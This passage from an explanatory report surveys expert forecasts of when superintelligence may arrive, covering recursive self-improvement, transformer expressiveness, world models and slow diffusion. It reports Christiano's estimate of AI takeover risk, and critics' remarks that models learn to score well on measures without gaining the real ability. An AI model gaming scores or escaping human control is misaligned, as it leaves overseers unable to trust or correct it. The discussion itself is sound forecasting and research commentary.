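The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use measurements from the same company, some of which are its employees' own estimates. The February date is also weak because the authors kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, and the model had given such runs a very low probability. When they also required a match with a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. The simple extrapolations, however, may give dates that are too late, because they ignore the further acceleration that more automation should bring. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.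 They say that the modelling may contain errors, but that these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but has since grown less comfortable doing so. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the findings provide no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI, because METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research. People with longer timelines often think a superhuman AI researcher would still lack data from other kinds of work, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't take a side. The lack of evidence is still a serious gap in the case for TED-AI before 2028, though it doesn't affect the forecast for SAR.

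People with similar views also differ on the odds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. In a debate with the more sceptical economist Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI that beats every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

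### Patel's change of mind

Patel started out more sceptical but reached a similar conclusion. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his November essay he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months.

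For a year and a half, Patel had argued that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this makes them much less useful at work than their test scores suggest. He still thinks so, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can’t be my video editor". But he now thinks that models could become excellent AI researchers without those abilities, and then produce successors that have them.

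Patel's case depends on comparing AI research with mathematics. Models have improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, and AI research has many of these. A researcher can measure how well a new design predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He thinks AI research suits models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so proofs without new concepts are of limited use to them, but AI companies will adopt a method nobody understands if it makes training more efficient.

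Patel uses the transformer to show what such progress might look like. Before its publication in 2017, many researchers had recognised that attention could help networks pass information across long passages of text. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If major advances come from combining existing ideas, machines that have a wide knowledge of the literature and can keep searching should be good at finding them.

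Patel next argues that narrow progress in AI research would improve AI in general. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve translation, but the transformer also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Developers first worked on reasoning models using school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same methods later helped in many other fields. Patel imagines automated researchers making as much progress in one year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would lead to systems that can learn a job as people do.

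Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected on X that choosing a good measure takes most of the effort, because models learn to score well without gaining the ability the score is supposed to represent. Patel replied in the November discussion by citing a study that he paid for and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, carried out. It compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers had better methods of filtering text and generating synthetic text, which takes no expertise outside machine learning. This answers Wu fairly well on pretraining. It is much weaker evidence about legal advice or management, where somebody still has to decide what a good result is before a model can train on it.

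### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human preferences while he led alignment research at OpenAI. He later worked on AI safety for the American government and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but gave his forecast as a private citizen.

In an interview published on 16 November, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three if development continues without slowing (Patel, 2026). By superintelligence he means AI so much better than humans at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This is a more demanding standard than Patel's own, and one in three is a high estimate for meeting it so soon, but Christiano still thinks superintelligence will probably not arrive within the year.

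He also put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%. That figure accounts for the possibility that developers take precautions, and he thinks the risk would be significantly higher if they proceeded at full speed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026). These are forecasts of a loss of control, which requires more than capability, so they are not estimates of the probability of superintelligence.

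Christiano expects rapid progress to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. He argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still acquire the abilities to outcompete people outside it. This is his answer to the worry that AI must first learn slowly from the real world. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

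### Amodei and Clark

Anthropic's leaders have expected very powerful AI for longer than most people, and they have a large financial interest in its arrival. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI 2027*. "Could" does not specify a probability, so he would not strictly be wrong if this didn't happen. *AI 2027* also notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

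Amodei has since spent more effort on slowing the technology down. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out what AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197*. Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule would make little sense unless he expected models to play a large part in building their successors.

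Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He told the audience of economists and officials that "The singularity is here" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), by which he meant a period in which AI advances science and technology so quickly that people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he pointed to AI's results in mathematics, its part in designing drugs and viruses, and its growing ability to run laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

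Clark's announcement is less dramatic than it sounds. Vernor Vinge, the writer he quoted, used "singularity" in 1993 for what would happen once "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark's examples mostly show an earlier stage, in which AI helps people make discoveries and sometimes makes them alone. Writing ten times as much code also doesn't necessarily produce ten times as much progress.

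Executives have an obvious motive to predict powerful AI, since such predictions attract investors. But when Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress, he found that executives had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. Forecasters with strong records in geopolitics did worse because they greatly underestimated progress.

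### Four paths from AGI to superintelligence

Most of these forecasts assume that superintelligence will follow soon after AI reaches human level. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study from June 2026, examines that assumption and describes four paths to superintelligence, which could all operate at once and reinforce one another.

One route to superhuman AI is to keep scaling systems that have already reached the human level. Genewein and colleagues suggest that millions or billions of copies, each running much faster than a person thinks, could amount to superintelligence even if no single copy were cleverer than a human. They are less sure that anyone could keep supplying the money, energy and other resources. They also expect high-quality human text to run out later this decade. Training on model-written text can make today's models worse, but more capable models might generate good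 data by running simulations and searching for better answers.

A new paradigm, such as an unfamiliar network design or training method, is another path. It might need far less data or energy, but it could bring its own bottlenecks, and its arrival is almost impossible to predict, according to the study. Researchers may look harder for one if current methods stop improving.

Superintelligence might also come from large groups of AGI systems working together, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. Such a group could be a fully automated company or a market in which AI agents trade services. AI systems can exchange information much faster than people, so an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. But researchers know little about how abilities emerge in such groups, and adding members might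 bring only small gains.

The remaining path is recursive self-improvement. If each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster, the growth rate rises, rather than staying constant as in exponential growth, and in theory growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Real systems reach limits well before that, and growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research, and that there is no historical case from which to estimate them.

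They also report a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe is not enough for AGI. The missing pieces include continual learning, much longer working memory and reliable decision-making in changing environments. However, they class the work on these problems as an evolution of the current paradigm. Most of it would count as ordinary refinement, so someone can accept the consensus and still expect current methods to succeed.

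The study does not settle on a date. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will be about a thousand times larger by the end of the decade, but progress might equally reach the natural limits of current methods by then. According to the study, progress is hard to predict because AI can make researchers more productive, while each new advance takes more research than the last. Both effects may grow exponentially, so a small difference between their rates will determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody can measure that difference reliably at an early stage.

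### Which premise matters most to whom

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends most on capability continuing to rise with effective compute. Amodei's 2025 forecast probably did as well, because he made it more than a year before Claude was leading much of Anthropic's research. If returns to compute fell sharply, both forecasts would lose their main support.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on the estimate that AI is already speeding up research by a factor of 1.7. Tadepalli suspects that more compute for experiments explains part of the acceleration at Anthropic. If compute explains most of that acceleration, the group's forecast should move back towards the longer one it published in August.

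Much of Patel's case would hold without that estimate. It depends on machines being able to check the results of AI research, as they can in mathematics. His case would be weakened more if models learned to score well on research benchmarks but their successors did not become more capable in general. Christiano's case depends most on skills learned inside a data centre carrying over to the outside world, because practice in the real world would take far longer than a year.

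Genewein and colleagues start from AGI, so the paths they describe do little to address doubts that current methods will get that far. Clark's prediction requires the least capability, because AI could speed up science as much as he expects while remaining worse than people at many other things.

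## The view that new ideas are needed first

Russell is one of several leading researchers who doubt that current methods will reach AGI. Others include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to work on an alternative, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. They expect machines to become far more capable, but they disagree about what is missing. Some of their arguments concern what a neural network can compute, while others concern how it learns or what it learns from. A good reply to one argument may not answer the others. For example, letting a model write out its reasoning increases what it can compute but doesn't help it learn from fewer examples.

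### Circuits and programs

Russell's most technical objection is that AI researchers have worked almost entirely on training circuits since 2012. In *Stuart Russell*, he calls programs "massively more expressive and capable than circuits".

A circuit consists of simple gates wired together so that signals travel in one direction, from input to output, and each gate operates once. The circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. Unlike a circuit, a program can repeat a step as many times as a problem requires. A few lines of code can add two numbers of any length, but an engineer building an adding circuit has to choose a maximum length first, and longer numbers need a bigger circuit.

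Russell argued in *If We Succeed* (2022) that circuits are therefore a poor way to capture general knowledge. He prefers probabilistic programming languages, which let people describe an uncertain situation in a short program and leave the calculations to general-purpose algorithms. The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began as a program of this kind. The program took a few minutes to write, but running it may build a model with hundreds of thousands of random variables. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports Russell's work on this alternative, gives the example of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, whose inventors needed a knowledge of physics that they did not get by looking at billions of earlier observatories.

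Russell also predicted in the 2022 essay that within a decade the field would probably move back towards modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw images and sound. He admitted that few shared this view. More than four years later, the leading systems still depend on very large neural networks.

His comparison with circuits is accurate in one important respect. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of successive operations before it produces each token (a word or part of a word), however hard the problem is. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what theorists have worked out about the implications. Many of the results involve a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates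 that grows no faster than some power of that length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and "majority" gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

Anything a transformer can compute in a single pass lies within TC⁰, provided the precision of its arithmetic grows only slowly with the length of the input. Theorists prove this by building a small circuit for each part of a layer and joining the circuits together. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it needs majority gates because attention averages over many tokens.

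*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains that TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. But it probably doesn't include deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, an example from *Let Me Think!* (2025), because following a route can take many steps that have to happen in order. This isn't certain, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems that computers can solve in polynomial time.

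Making the model wider would not help much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth would probably need a width that grew faster than any power of the input's length to escape TC⁰. Letting the depth grow very slowly with the input would probably be enough. The mathematics supports Russell on this point, because there is a limit that one kind of scaling cannot remove.

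A model that reasons in writing can do more successive steps than a single pass allows, because it reads back each token it has produced. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how such a model's power increases with the amount it may write.

| Reasoning tokens allowed for an input of length n | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
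| About n | At most those that a simple computer can solve in about n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can solve |

The proof of the last row shows how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols along an endless tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes down every move the machine makes. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, it adds up the earlier moves to get the machine's current position, looks back to the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

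The theorems idealise transformers, and no real model can write forever. But a laptop has finite memory too, and people still think of it as running programs. Software around a model can also store the model's notes outside the text it is currently reading. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) cites theoretical work on how the whole system's power depends on this external memory. An agent can write an ordinary program and run it. Russell's objection, as a claim about what can be computed, therefore applies to a single pass through a network and not to the systems companies now sell.

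### What training can find

Even if a theorem proves that some setting of a model's parameters solves a problem, training may not find that setting. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of real ones, and found that predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success.

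Their clearest example is parity, a task within TC⁰ that involves deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on 65,536 examples with eight digits each. The transformers classified between 49.7% and 59.1% of these training examples correctly, when guessing would get about 50%. Memorising the answers for all 256 possible strings would have done better. They suspect that parity is hard to learn because changing any digit reverses the answer. Earlier theory suggests that this leaves the correct parameter settings isolated, with little nearby to guide training towards them.

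The transformers also had trouble combining steps. They learned to look up one item in a sequence, but when a second lookup depended on the result of the first, they succeeded only with the shortest inputs. They never learned to chain three lookups. In another task, they failed at first to check whether a network contained a particular link, but learned once the researchers gave feedback on every link instead of only on the final answer. At least some of these failures therefore come from how the transformers were trained, not from their design.

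Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models without training them on these tasks. With written reasoning turned off, the models reliably solved only tasks that amounted to finding a single item in a list. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most versions of the tasks up to the largest size tested, but it failed at adding long binary numbers. The reply to Russell therefore holds in practice as well as in theory, at least on small puzzles.

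*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a proof that transformers with written reasoning keep their full power even if one counts only solutions that an idealised learning procedure would eventually find. It is unclear how far this result applies to real training, and nobody has a general theory of which skills real training will produce. Russell could also fall back on the narrower claim that programs state knowledge so compactly that a learner who thinks in programs needs far fewer examples.

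Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher, proposes combining the two approaches by having a neural network suggest an answer and a system of explicit rules check its logic (Brodsky, *Beyond big models*). Developers already do something similar when they score a model's programs by running them, or give the model software that checks proofs. If such checks are enough, Rossi's idea is an ordinary refinement of current methods.

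### Learning from a few examples

Russell's estimate that a person needs four or five examples and a machine needs billions is rough, but few people dispute that the gap is very large. He noted in 2022 that language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, yet still had only a brittle understanding of it. The gap matters most where examples are scarce. The internet contains a great deal of computer code, for instance, but very few records of private negotiations.

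A common reply is that people only appear to learn from little data, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution prepared their brains. On this view, pretraining should be compared with evolution plus childhood, not childhood alone. Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, considered this reply in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*. He accepts it for vision, hearing and movement. For example, teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, but he thinks that by the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive.

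He doesn't accept this explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped people for them. He concludes that if people still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, they "might have just better machine learning, period". He regards this as proof that a better method is possible, but adds that it would be harder to build if human neurons do more computation than researchers think.

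This is a strong argument against the simplest version of the evolutionary reply, but it isn't conclusive. A student of algebra relies on language, memory and a sense of space, all much older than algebra, so evolution may have prepared people for mathematics indirectly.

A better reply from defenders of current methods is that a model needs its vast data only once. After pretraining, it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Altabaa and colleagues gave their language models three solved examples of each puzzle. Developers can also copy a trained model as often as they like, whereas every medical student has to learn anatomy from the beginning. Inefficient learning then makes AI expensive but doesn't limit what it can do, as long as the data exist or a computer can generate them.

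That condition holds for chess, mathematics and much of programming, but it often fails for work that nobody records or whose results take months to appear.

### Generalisation

Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is generalisation, or how well a learner applies what it knows to unfamiliar situations. Learning from few examples is part of this, but a learner with plenty of examples could still fail when the task changes slightly. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

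Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model fixed it but introduced a second bug. When he pointed that out, it brought back the first. He found it hard to understand how a system with such high test scores could do this.

His explanation begins with two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that when companies choose tasks for reinforcement learning, they often take ideas from the tests they want their next model to do well on. A model trained this way could get excellent scores without becoming equally good at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

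Another possible defect is the lack of a good value function, an internal estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a model in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning gets no feedback until it finishes the task. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he does not think they are the missing idea, because a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly.

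He divides the recent history of AI into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk investment because adding data and compute to pretraining was known to give a better model, while a research project might produce nothing. But the supply of data is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do. He concludes that the field is returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

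Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Headlines had made his view sound like a prediction that progress would stop. The clarification fits badly with his remark to Patel that current work would "go some distance and then peter out", unless he meant it would peter out as a route to human-like learning. Progress more broadly did not peter out in 2026.

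François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, makes a related complaint about how developers fix models' failures. His textbook, Deep Learning with Python, gives the example of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. Language models tended to give the standard answer even when someone had changed the details so that it no longer made sense. Developers later fixed such examples, but the models could still fail after another small change. The book calls this "whack-a-mole" and says that more than 25,000 people are employed full time to review failures and suggest better answers.

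The usual answer is that enough patches can add up to a general ability. If developers train a model on thousands of different kinds of task, very few new tasks will be completely unlike those. Patel's history of reasoning models seems to support this, since methods that developers first tried on school mathematics later worked in many other fields. But developers reused only the training method, and trained models again for each new subject. Sutskever's complaint is that the skills themselves do not carry over well enough.

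Patel's comment that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos is close to what Sutskever's account predicts. It also shows how much a system can achieve despite this weakness. The first student may have a disappointing career in general but could still do very well in a job that consisted of competitive programming, and AI research may be closer to that than most jobs are.

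Sutskever says he has ideas about how to make models generalise as people do, but he won't describe them because companies no longer discuss such things freely. Outsiders can therefore assess his account of the problem but not his solution. His company had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, so he has a financial reason to say that the industry is missing something.

### Learning after release

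A new employee knows little about the company at first but may be useful within months. A model does not improve with practice in this way, because its parameters normally stay fixed in use. Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has led people to overlook this kind of learning. The term suggests a finished machine that can already do every job, but by that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people depend on learning as they go.

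He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old, who knows little but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would learn partly on the job, by trial and error. Patel pointed out that many copies could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. This might produce a single system that could do every job in the economy, even if AI never sped up AI research.

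If Sutskever and Patel are right, continual learning is needed for AGI and could also lead to superintelligence by itself. The lack of it is therefore an unusual argument for long timelines. AI may spread more slowly through ordinary work while the ability is missing, but its arrival could bring very rapid change.

The existing substitutes, an agent's notes and periodic retraining, work best for knowledge that people can write down, such as a client's preferences or the layout of a program. They work less well for skills such as playing the violin, which a student has to practise even with perfect notes from every lesson.

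Changing the parameters during use is difficult, partly because training a network on new material can damage what it learned before. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that scaling up existing techniques might be enough to solve this problem, or that "one or two new breakthroughs" might be necessary (interview in Kinas 2026, *Insights from the Frontier*). He said the same of long-term planning and true creativity.

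Both sides agree that continual learning would be valuable, but they disagree, mostly about how hard it is to achieve. If it requires a new rule for updating a network while the network is in use, it is difficult to predict how long finding that rule will take.

### Models of the physical world

LeCun objects to what current models learn about. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he still called large language models a dead end. In October he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report.

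LeCun thinks language models have succeeded because language is easy for machines. Text consists of a limited set of tokens, so a model can assign a probability to every token that might come next. No model can do this for every possible next frame of a video. In one of the interviews that Kinas collected, LeCun described a camera that turns slowly around a room and then stops. A system that has to continue the video can predict more walls, people and perhaps a door, but not each person's face or the texture of their clothes. A system that tries to predict every pixel therefore uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details.

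LeCun wants AI to learn a world model instead. Given the state of the world and an action, a world model predicts the state that will follow:

next state = f(current state, action)

A machine with a good world model could predict the results of possible actions and choose the ones that led to a given goal. LeCun's proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its encoder turns camera images into compact descriptions. Its predictor takes a description and a possible action and predicts the description of a later image. Training compares this prediction with the encoder's description of the image that came next. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, it can leave out details it can't predict.

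This approach fails if the encoder gives every scene the same description, because the predictor will then always be right and the system will have learned nothing. Much of the research on JEPAs is about preventing this. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents a version that learns directly from pixels and trains stably.

LeCun also expects world models to help with planning. Someone travelling from New York to Paris decides to catch a plane, which means getting to the airport, which means finding a taxi. They work out the smaller steps as they go, without planning each muscle movement. LeCun calls planning at several levels of detail "completely unsolved" in AI. A JEPA could help because predictions about the next hundredth of a second can include a lot of detail, while predictions further ahead have to be more abstract.

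His evidence is mostly what machines still can't do. Teenagers learn to drive in hours, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions. No company has built a robot that can do an unfamiliar household task without training, either. Sutskever's point about car-loving five-year-olds weakens the driving example, because a teenager has had many years of practice at seeing.

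In a study published on 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero found that a small model with well-chosen training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger (reported in Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). The study is good evidence that size can't make up for unsuitable data. It doesn't show that a small world model could write software or prove theorems, because it compares the two approaches only on the kind of task LeCun prefers.

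Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, replies that LeCun separates language models from world models too sharply, because a language model already fits the definition of a world model in a very restricted form. Its "world" is the text so far, and its only action is to add one token. Researchers could therefore move gradually from language models towards systems with richer states and actions, without starting again.

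Dubois also explains why that would be difficult. Language models can learn from the whole internet without anyone labelling it, and the transformer suits text very well. A system that learns the effects of actions needs records of which action someone took and what happened next, which are much scarcer, and it may also need a different kind of network. Dubois's reply makes LeCun's goal look closer to current methods, but it also suggests why the money spent on text may not be enough to reach it.

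LeCun accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, which he says involve predictable sequences. That description does not fit a proof that mathematicians failed to find for generations. A better explanation for the models' strength in these subjects is that a computer can check the answers. The success of software agents also casts some doubt on his claim about planning, because an agent that works for hours on a large program has to divide the project into parts and the parts into steps, and it can do this in writing.

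LeCun's case is strongest for robots, but the usual definitions of AGI and superintelligence leave out physical skills. His argument rules out superintelligence by current methods only if machines need a feel for the physical world to do purely mental work. This is plausible for some engineering and laboratory science, but much less so for law or software. Hassabis shares part of LeCun's concern. He said in January that AI did not yet have the right world models for planning a robot's journey, but he expects language models to be a very important part of the final system.

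### When the missing ideas might come

Not everyone who thinks new ideas are needed expects a long wait. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was "5 to 20" years away, which is between 2030 and 2045 counting from November 2025. The early end of that range is close to Patel's own forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030.

In January Hassabis gave even odds that scaling up existing methods "with some tweaks" would be enough for AGI. If not, he thought fewer than five breakthroughs were still needed, and he expected AGI in five to ten years. He has since shortened that forecast to two or three years, which implies that he does not expect the missing ideas, if there are any, to be very hard to find.

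Russell allows for a much longer wait. He likes to quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. McCarthy thought this would take between five and 500 years. Russell wrote in 2022 that the estimate "remains true today", although he also expects AGI within decades.

These differences come partly from how many ideas each person thinks are missing, and partly from how they expect people to find them. Sutskever says the industry has more companies than ideas. LeCun says everyone in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench", because a company that tried something else would fall behind its rivals. If they are right, more money may not bring the missing ideas much sooner. Both men run companies that offer an alternative, so they benefit if investors believe them.

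Sutskever also argues that developing important ideas takes little compute. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep-learning boom, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he compares to about two of today's. Small teams with good ideas should therefore have a chance of making a breakthrough, which could come with little warning.

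Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A small company with 50 promising ideas might not be able to tell which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company has enough compute to find out, since its rivals use much of theirs to serve customers. If Patel is right, how soon anyone recognises the idea Sutskever is looking for may still depend on the spending he criticises.

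The need for new ideas also doesn't settle how worried people should be. Russell fears human extinction, whereas Forlini's (2026) interview with LeCun is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. If someone thinks that today's models are a single breakthrough away from learning as people do, and that any of several laboratories could make it, they have good reason to prepare for superintelligence soon.

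## The view that AI will keep improving but change will be gradual

Some experts expect AI to keep improving quickly, but doubt that it will suddenly become superintelligent or suddenly transform the world. They usually argue that AI will improve step by step, without an intelligence explosion, or that people and organisations will need decades to make full use of AI, however capable it becomes, or both.

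AI's capabilities could improve gradually without its effects being gradual, and the reverse is also possible. A superintelligence could be built next year and still have slow effects. AI might also improve slowly, yet one modest advance, such as answering customers' calls reliably, might eliminate most of an industry's jobs within two years. Only the claim about capability bears directly on whether investment in current methods will produce machines far more capable than humans.

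### From invention to use

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" in an unusual sense that includes electricity and the internet, and argue that AI, like those technologies, will change the economy over decades and remain a tool that people control. They call this the median outcome but give no probabilities.

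In their account, invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person or business decides to use a product, and diffusion happens as its use spreads through the economy. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in research need not cause sudden change elsewhere. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and give examples of each step.

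| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much users gain | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People take time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
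| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Adaptation usually takes longest, as in Narayanan's example of the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work.

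Narayanan uses radiology as an example of a job that has survived even though AI can do much of it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute radiology's survival to any identified thing that radiologists do better than AI.

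He also distinguishes how many people use AI from how much they use it. According to early figures in his slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, the range he gives. The figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so they illustrate the method better than the current size of the effect.

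In November 2026 he and Kapoor restated the view with the researcher Rishi Bommasani while announcing STABL, a non-profit research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that stand in its way. Many AI executives take the power seriously and overlook the bottlenecks. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions tend to do the reverse. The "missing quadrant" is the small group of people who take both seriously.

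Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years however quickly a machine finds the drug. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials but consider ways to speed them up, such as testing some drugs in computer simulations or redesigning how regulators work. The forecast of "decades" is therefore less firm than it sounds, because some of the effects would arrive sooner if governments took their advice.

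None of this is evidence against superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. A machine that could design a cure for every disease would be superhuman as soon as it produced the designs, even if no patient was treated for ten years.

### A company that adopts its own AI

People who expect faster change reply that AI research can avoid most of these delays. When an AI company uses its own model to design the next one, its staff already know the tool, most of the experiments need no regulator's approval, and the company can use a better training method as soon as it finds one. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software improvements don't require manufacturing, so they could come faster than society can prepare for them. It also argues that soon after AI can do this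 research, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI systems as researchers than there are leading human researchers. Patel, quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), adds that today's models already work at about ten times human speed.

If that is right, most of the limits in Narayanan's table matter only after somebody has built superintelligence. Claude's share of Anthropic's research also rose between February and August, which suggests that adoption inside an AI company takes months, not decades.

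In September 2026 Narayanan warned against taking Anthropic's figures as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He argued that handing a task to AI is several steps short of faster progress, and he pointed to software engineering as a precedent. At many companies, AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would then do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, and they would remain a bottleneck even when AI did 100% of the tasks.

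He also worries that science as a whole may not speed up when individual scientists do. By most measures, he says, researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed. AI could make this worse, because people who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Russell has the same worry about companies that all pursue one strategy.

The software precedent is a good reason to distrust counts of automated tasks. It is a weaker guide to AI research, where a team can often measure directly whether a new method produces a better model. METR's later report on Anthropic suggests that some of the company's automation has already sped up progress.

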